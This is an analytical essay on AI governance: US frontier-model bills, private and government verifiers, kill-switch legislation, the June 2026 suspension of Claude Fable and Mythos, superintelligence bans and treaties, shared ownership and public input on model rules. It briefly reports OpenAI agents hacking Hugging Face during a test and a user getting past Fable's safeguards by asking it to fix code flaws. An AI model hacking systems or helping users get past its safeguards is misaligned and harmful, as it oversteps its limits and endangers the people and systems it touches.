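|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models | None |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government must approve each advanced model | None |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government can block models that look unacceptably dangerous | Government can set them |

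All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block a model's public deployment, and leave stronger state laws in place. The SAFE draft goes further by covering models that companies use only internally and by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

That liability acts directly on effects and would help the hospital patient. It might not help the restaurants, depending on whose intention counted. Ana's assistant did what she wanted, even if its developer never thought of phantom bookings.

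### What counts as a catastrophe

The original July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have helped with a weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a serious crime, or evaded control. If a million personal agents each did $2,000 in damage in separate incidents, the total would be $2 billion, but none of the incidents would meet the threshold.

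The definition also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". A president who used a model to suppress opponents might argue that his orders were lawful, and a court would have to decide whether they were before the Act could apply.

Under the July text, verifiers judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a medical model would save 100 lives a year and has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people. That risk amounts to ten expected deaths a year, so the model passes easily. But the test compares total benefits with total risks, regardless of whether the people at risk share the benefits. The patients saved might live in rich countries, for example, while the attack could kill people anywhere.

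The July version covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the regulator could raise this threshold but not lower it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms get three times as much out of the same computing each year. At that rate, a developer could use 1/81 of the calculations four years later to match a model just above the threshold, and the July version would not cover the new model.

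### Who checks the checkers

The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would be private organisations that compete for customers. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this idea, argues that no legislature can write testing methods that keep up with AI. Under the Act, verifiers could improve their own methods, and the government could revoke their licences if the models they approved turned out to be unsafe.

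Verifiers who depend on developers for business may still be reluctant to fail them. Credit-rating agencies faced a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave top ratings to mortgage bonds whose issuers paid for the ratings. Under the July text, a verifier could lose its licence over an unsafe model unless it had already reported the problem and recommended an adequate repair. A lenient verifier would therefore risk its whole business, though it would lose the licence only after the model had proved unsafe.

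Large developers could also turn regulation to their advantage. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) cites a paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology that warns of "regulatory moats", rules that established companies can afford and newcomers can't. The paper also notes that industry proposals mostly concern catastrophes and may miss harm to civil rights. The July text partly addresses the first problem by reserving its strictest duties for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

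Companies also try to influence the laws themselves. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticises a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated among legislators. He considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might have made dangerous models legally harder to block. But the public can hardly do without industry's expertise, because few other people understand these systems. One member of the group that wrote *Trust but Verify* now works at Anthropic, and one of its advisers works at OpenAI.

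Government evaluators, as in the SAFE draft, wouldn't depend on developers for business, but they would face the same scientific difficulty. In comments on an earlier framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that there are no agreed methods for measuring recursive self-improvement, loss of control or even a model's ability to help make weapons. It added that a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks still lacked a settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. A poor test could lead an evaluator to block a safe model or approve a dangerous one. But a developer deciding alone would have the same poor tests and a financial reason to believe reassuring results.

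### Delay, and the race with China

Most of the SAFE draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If costs fall fourfold a year, as estimated, a given AI ability would by then cost an eighth as much. The power to halt a model in an emergency would take effect almost immediately, but it would help only if officials could recognise the emergency in time.

Zuckerberg has the opposite worry. In Meta's essay he writes that delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign models race ahead. A review before each release would set American companies back less than that suggests. Suppose an American company is six months ahead of its Chinese rivals and must wait a month before every release. Its lead in released products would shrink to five months but stay there, because the company can work on the next model while it waits.

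On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined possible legislation that included a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. If each model takes four months to build, adding three months to each round means that the company builds four models in the time it would have taken to build seven, so a rival that didn't wait could overtake it.

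The rule is meant to cause this slowness, which would give improvements time to reach everyone before a self-improving system got too far ahead. The SAFE draft would let officials set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", and Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Such a rule would do the most for Zuckerberg's balance of power, but his objection about China also applies to it most strongly, and only an agreement with China would remove the conflict.

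Congress may not pass any of these bills soon. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. But Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If he vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, so the Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

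### Orders to stop

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, deals with models already in use. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that a company could pay $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

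The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, but the bill might not have covered that incident. It applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing, while the breach began during a test of an unreleased model. Congress could fix that by changing a few words, but a change in wording wouldn't be enough for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

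A court could also order developers to stop. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices, which lets a judge forbid a practice without first calculating anyone's damages. A suit under that law is therefore better suited to shared harms than a claim for a refund.

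The plaintiffs still have to show that they themselves lost money or property. A nonprofit can sometimes meet this test. In 2023 the state's supreme court allowed an association of doctors to do so by pointing to the staff time it had spent responding to an insurer's policy. A judge may still decide that legislators should settle a question this large. An order would also bind only the defendants, leaving developers in other countries free to continue. Even an unsuccessful suit can be useful if the court makes the companies hand over internal documents about undisclosed risks.

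### Deciding who gets a model first

Developers already restrict some models without being ordered to. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, many of which maintain widely used software, instead of releasing it to the public. Restricting deployment in this way is meant to change the model's effects. If the makers of a web browser can use the model to search for flaws before criminals have it, everyone who uses the browser is safer, including people who don't use Claude.

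Anthropic chose the organisations, though, and those left out had to face attackers without the same help. A bank on the list gains an advantage over banks left off it, and a village waterworks is unlikely to be on any list. A public body could choose more fairly, but some organisations would still have to get access first, because releasing the model to everyone at once would give it to criminals at the same time as defenders.

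Zuckerberg's alternative is to give the government partly trained models, called checkpoints, along with engineers to help it repair critical systems. If training took four months and the government got a copy after two, it would have two months to make repairs before the model was finished, without delaying the public release.

This proposal would cover models that are used before release, which rules that apply only to releases would miss. OpenAI put its Navier–Stokes model to work before training had ended, and a government with access to checkpoints would at least have known what the model could do. But a partly trained model may lack the abilities that make the finished one dangerous, so a reassuring early test could mislead. Every extra copy of the weights also increases the risk of theft. And Zuckerberg's plan informs officials but doesn't let them block a release, so if they found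 something they couldn't repair in two months, the release could go ahead anyway.

### The week Fable disappeared

In June 2026 the American government showed that it could remove a model from public use with a letter. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 three days before the letter arrived. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models* describes Fable 5 as a locked-down version of Mythos 5, which the company had held back from the public. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for the company. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for all its customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

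Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a program's code and fix its flaws. It said that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said the process should be set out in law, open, fair and based on technical facts. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, and Fable returned the next day.

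A court or an independent panel could have examined the evidence behind the order in private within days. An open hearing could have taught criminals how to get around the safeguards if they were as weak as the government feared. A defender of the order could say that speed matters more than procedure when a model might help attackers, and that the public lost a new product for less than three weeks. But without any independent check, a government could use the same power against a company that had merely annoyed it.

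The order also bears on whether an assistant is personal, because neither Fable's users nor Anthropic chose to switch it off. Someone running an open-weight model at home would have kept access to it. That is an argument for open weights, but it also means governments can't rely on such orders to contain open-weight models.

### Countries that build no frontier models

For people outside the United States, the Fable order meant that a foreign government could remove their assistant because of their nationality. They couldn't vote that government out, and most couldn't easily challenge the order in court. A hospital in Manila that depended on the model would have had no more warning than anyone else.

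Two Singapore-based researchers writing for the Lowy Institute warn that access to superintelligence will depend on chips, electricity and data centres, many of which other countries control. In 2015 Zuckerberg defended subsidised Facebook access for developing countries in much the same language he now uses about AI. United Nations investigators later documented Facebook's role in spreading hate speech in Myanmar. The researchers don't blame cheap access for the violence, but they argue that a company that expands quickly and moderates poorly can make such harm worse. A platform can also harm people who have never had an account.

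Such countries have several options, though none is as good as having a leading developer to regulate. They can build their own models, as Singapore has done with SEA-LION, which is designed around Southeast Asian languages and cultures. They can keep copies of open-weight models, which nobody can switch off from abroad. They can also bargain as a group. Southeast Asia has nearly 700 million people, and a company that wants billions of users might accept a duty to report incidents there, or to give notice before ending a service, in return for access to that market.

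A developer could defy that threat, since a small country may need the assistant more than the developer needs that country's customers. Meta would also have to put American law ahead of any promise it made to Indonesia. Such bargaining can improve how a company behaves, but it can't restrain the government with power over that company.

### Agreements not to build it

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The signatories want public support because they think people everywhere should have a say before anyone risks a mistake that could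 kill them.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent US ban on superintelligence. According to WLRN, a summary of their bill defines superintelligence as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that are capable enough to dominate people. The first part of that definition nearly describes AGI, which some executives think they have already built, so a law based on it might ban existing products. Nobody could be convicted under a law based on DeepMind's much stricter definition, because there is no way to run the test it requires.

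The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, avoids this problem by limiting computing power instead. In late 2025 its researchers drafted a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. Owners of more than about 16 leading chips of that time would have to register them and accept inspections. Sixteen such chips would take about five years to reach the limit, while 10,000 could reach it in three days, so inspectors could concentrate on large collections of chips. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training, since better algorithms would otherwise make the limit meaningless.

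China and the United States would each fear that the other had a hidden data centre. Inspectors would have some advantages, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a large data centre can use as much electricity as a city. Countries accepted inspections of nuclear sites during the Cold War despite deep distrust, though some still built weapons in secret.

Open-weight models are a bigger problem than they were in 2025. People have already downloaded models trained well beyond the proposed limit, and a treaty can't undo that. It could still prevent the next generation, and the models people already have are not superintelligent. But if someone found a much better way of using them, the world would need to find out quickly, and monitoring would have to cover many more computers.

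Opponents also point out that about 60 million people die each year, and that a superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. If the technology would have been safe, a ten-year ban would let a great many people die who could have been saved. Supporters can reply that researchers could keep using existing AI to develop medicines, and that governments could still lift the ban later. Which side is right depends mostly on how likely a disaster would be, and a treaty would leave that judgment to institutions that might be hard to trust. For instance, the body that enforced the ban would be the obvious place for a government to build its own superintelligence.

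### Owning it together

Other proposals accept that someone will build superintelligence and try to change who owns it. In a 2025 paper, Nick Bostrom suggested "Open Global Investment", in which people and governments around the world could buy shares in the companies developing AGI. He didn't present this as ideal, but thought it could be fairer than a secret national project and easier to achieve than a new international agency, because countries already have laws about companies and shareholders.

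Share ownership follows wealth. The richest tenth of the world's people own about three-quarters of its wealth and the poorest half own about 2%, so if everyone invested in proportion to their wealth, the poorest half would hold about 2% of the votes. Governments could improve on this by investing for their citizens, as Norway does through a fund that owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares for fewer than six million people. But a poor country would have little to invest, and the Fable order suggests how easily the host government could override foreign shareholders.

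Wide investment could still reduce one kind of harm. A fund that owned all ten companies in the layoff example would bear all the lost sales, so it would have a reason to object to the layoffs. It would have no such reason if the harm fell on people who didn't buy from the companies, so wide investment can't replace rules that protect those people.

A government could instead treat AI companies somewhat like banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework in which each AI company would need a public charter, renewable every ten years. Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more. Their boards would include a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and no company could own both AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them. This framework addresses control more directly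 than any of the three frontier bills.

If Congress approved charters, companies would have a strong reason to spend heavily on elections. A president's party could also threaten a company's charter to influence what its assistants told voters. Long-term charters, public reasons for each decision and appeals to a court would make such threats harder to carry out, much as they do for banks and broadcasters.

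Public bodies can also build models. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the country's supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model, along with its training data and methods. Anyone can use it without a company's permission, and outsiders can examine how it was trained. But it was far less capable than the best commercial models. A public model like this can guarantee everyone a basic assistant. To match the leading developers, taxpayers would have to pay for data centres on the same scale, and the government would then hold the concentrated power that people were worried about.

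### Asking the public to write the rules

People can influence a model's behaviour without owning it. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. Participants could add their own statements and vote on one another's, and they cast more than 38,000 votes on 1,127 statements. The researchers turned the widely supported statements into a constitution and trained a small model on it.

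About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own, but the public's version put more weight on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's principles did as well as a comparison model on tests of language and mathematics, and showed less social bias on all nine dimensions measured. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from different countries to judge answers on contested subjects. It compared their judgments with its Model Spec, then made some of the changes this comparison suggested and declined others.

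In both experiments, the company kept the final decision. Participants mainly considered how an assistant should answer its user, which users can already influence to some extent. Neither experiment covered whether a company should release a model that might help someone make a virus, or use a stronger model to build its successor. A thousand participants can't speak for everyone such decisions would affect, and few would know enough to judge the evidence without help.

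Ireland dealt with some of these problems by combining a citizens' assembly with a referendum. In 2016 and 2017, a representative group of 99 citizens spent several weekends hearing experts and advocates on both sides of the abortion question. The assembly recommended changing the constitution. Parliament then called a referendum, and in 2018 about two-thirds of voters approved the change. The citizens had time to learn, and the vote that followed was binding. A government could use a similar assembly to decide which risks a developer may impose on other people, provided it agreed in advance to act on the answer.
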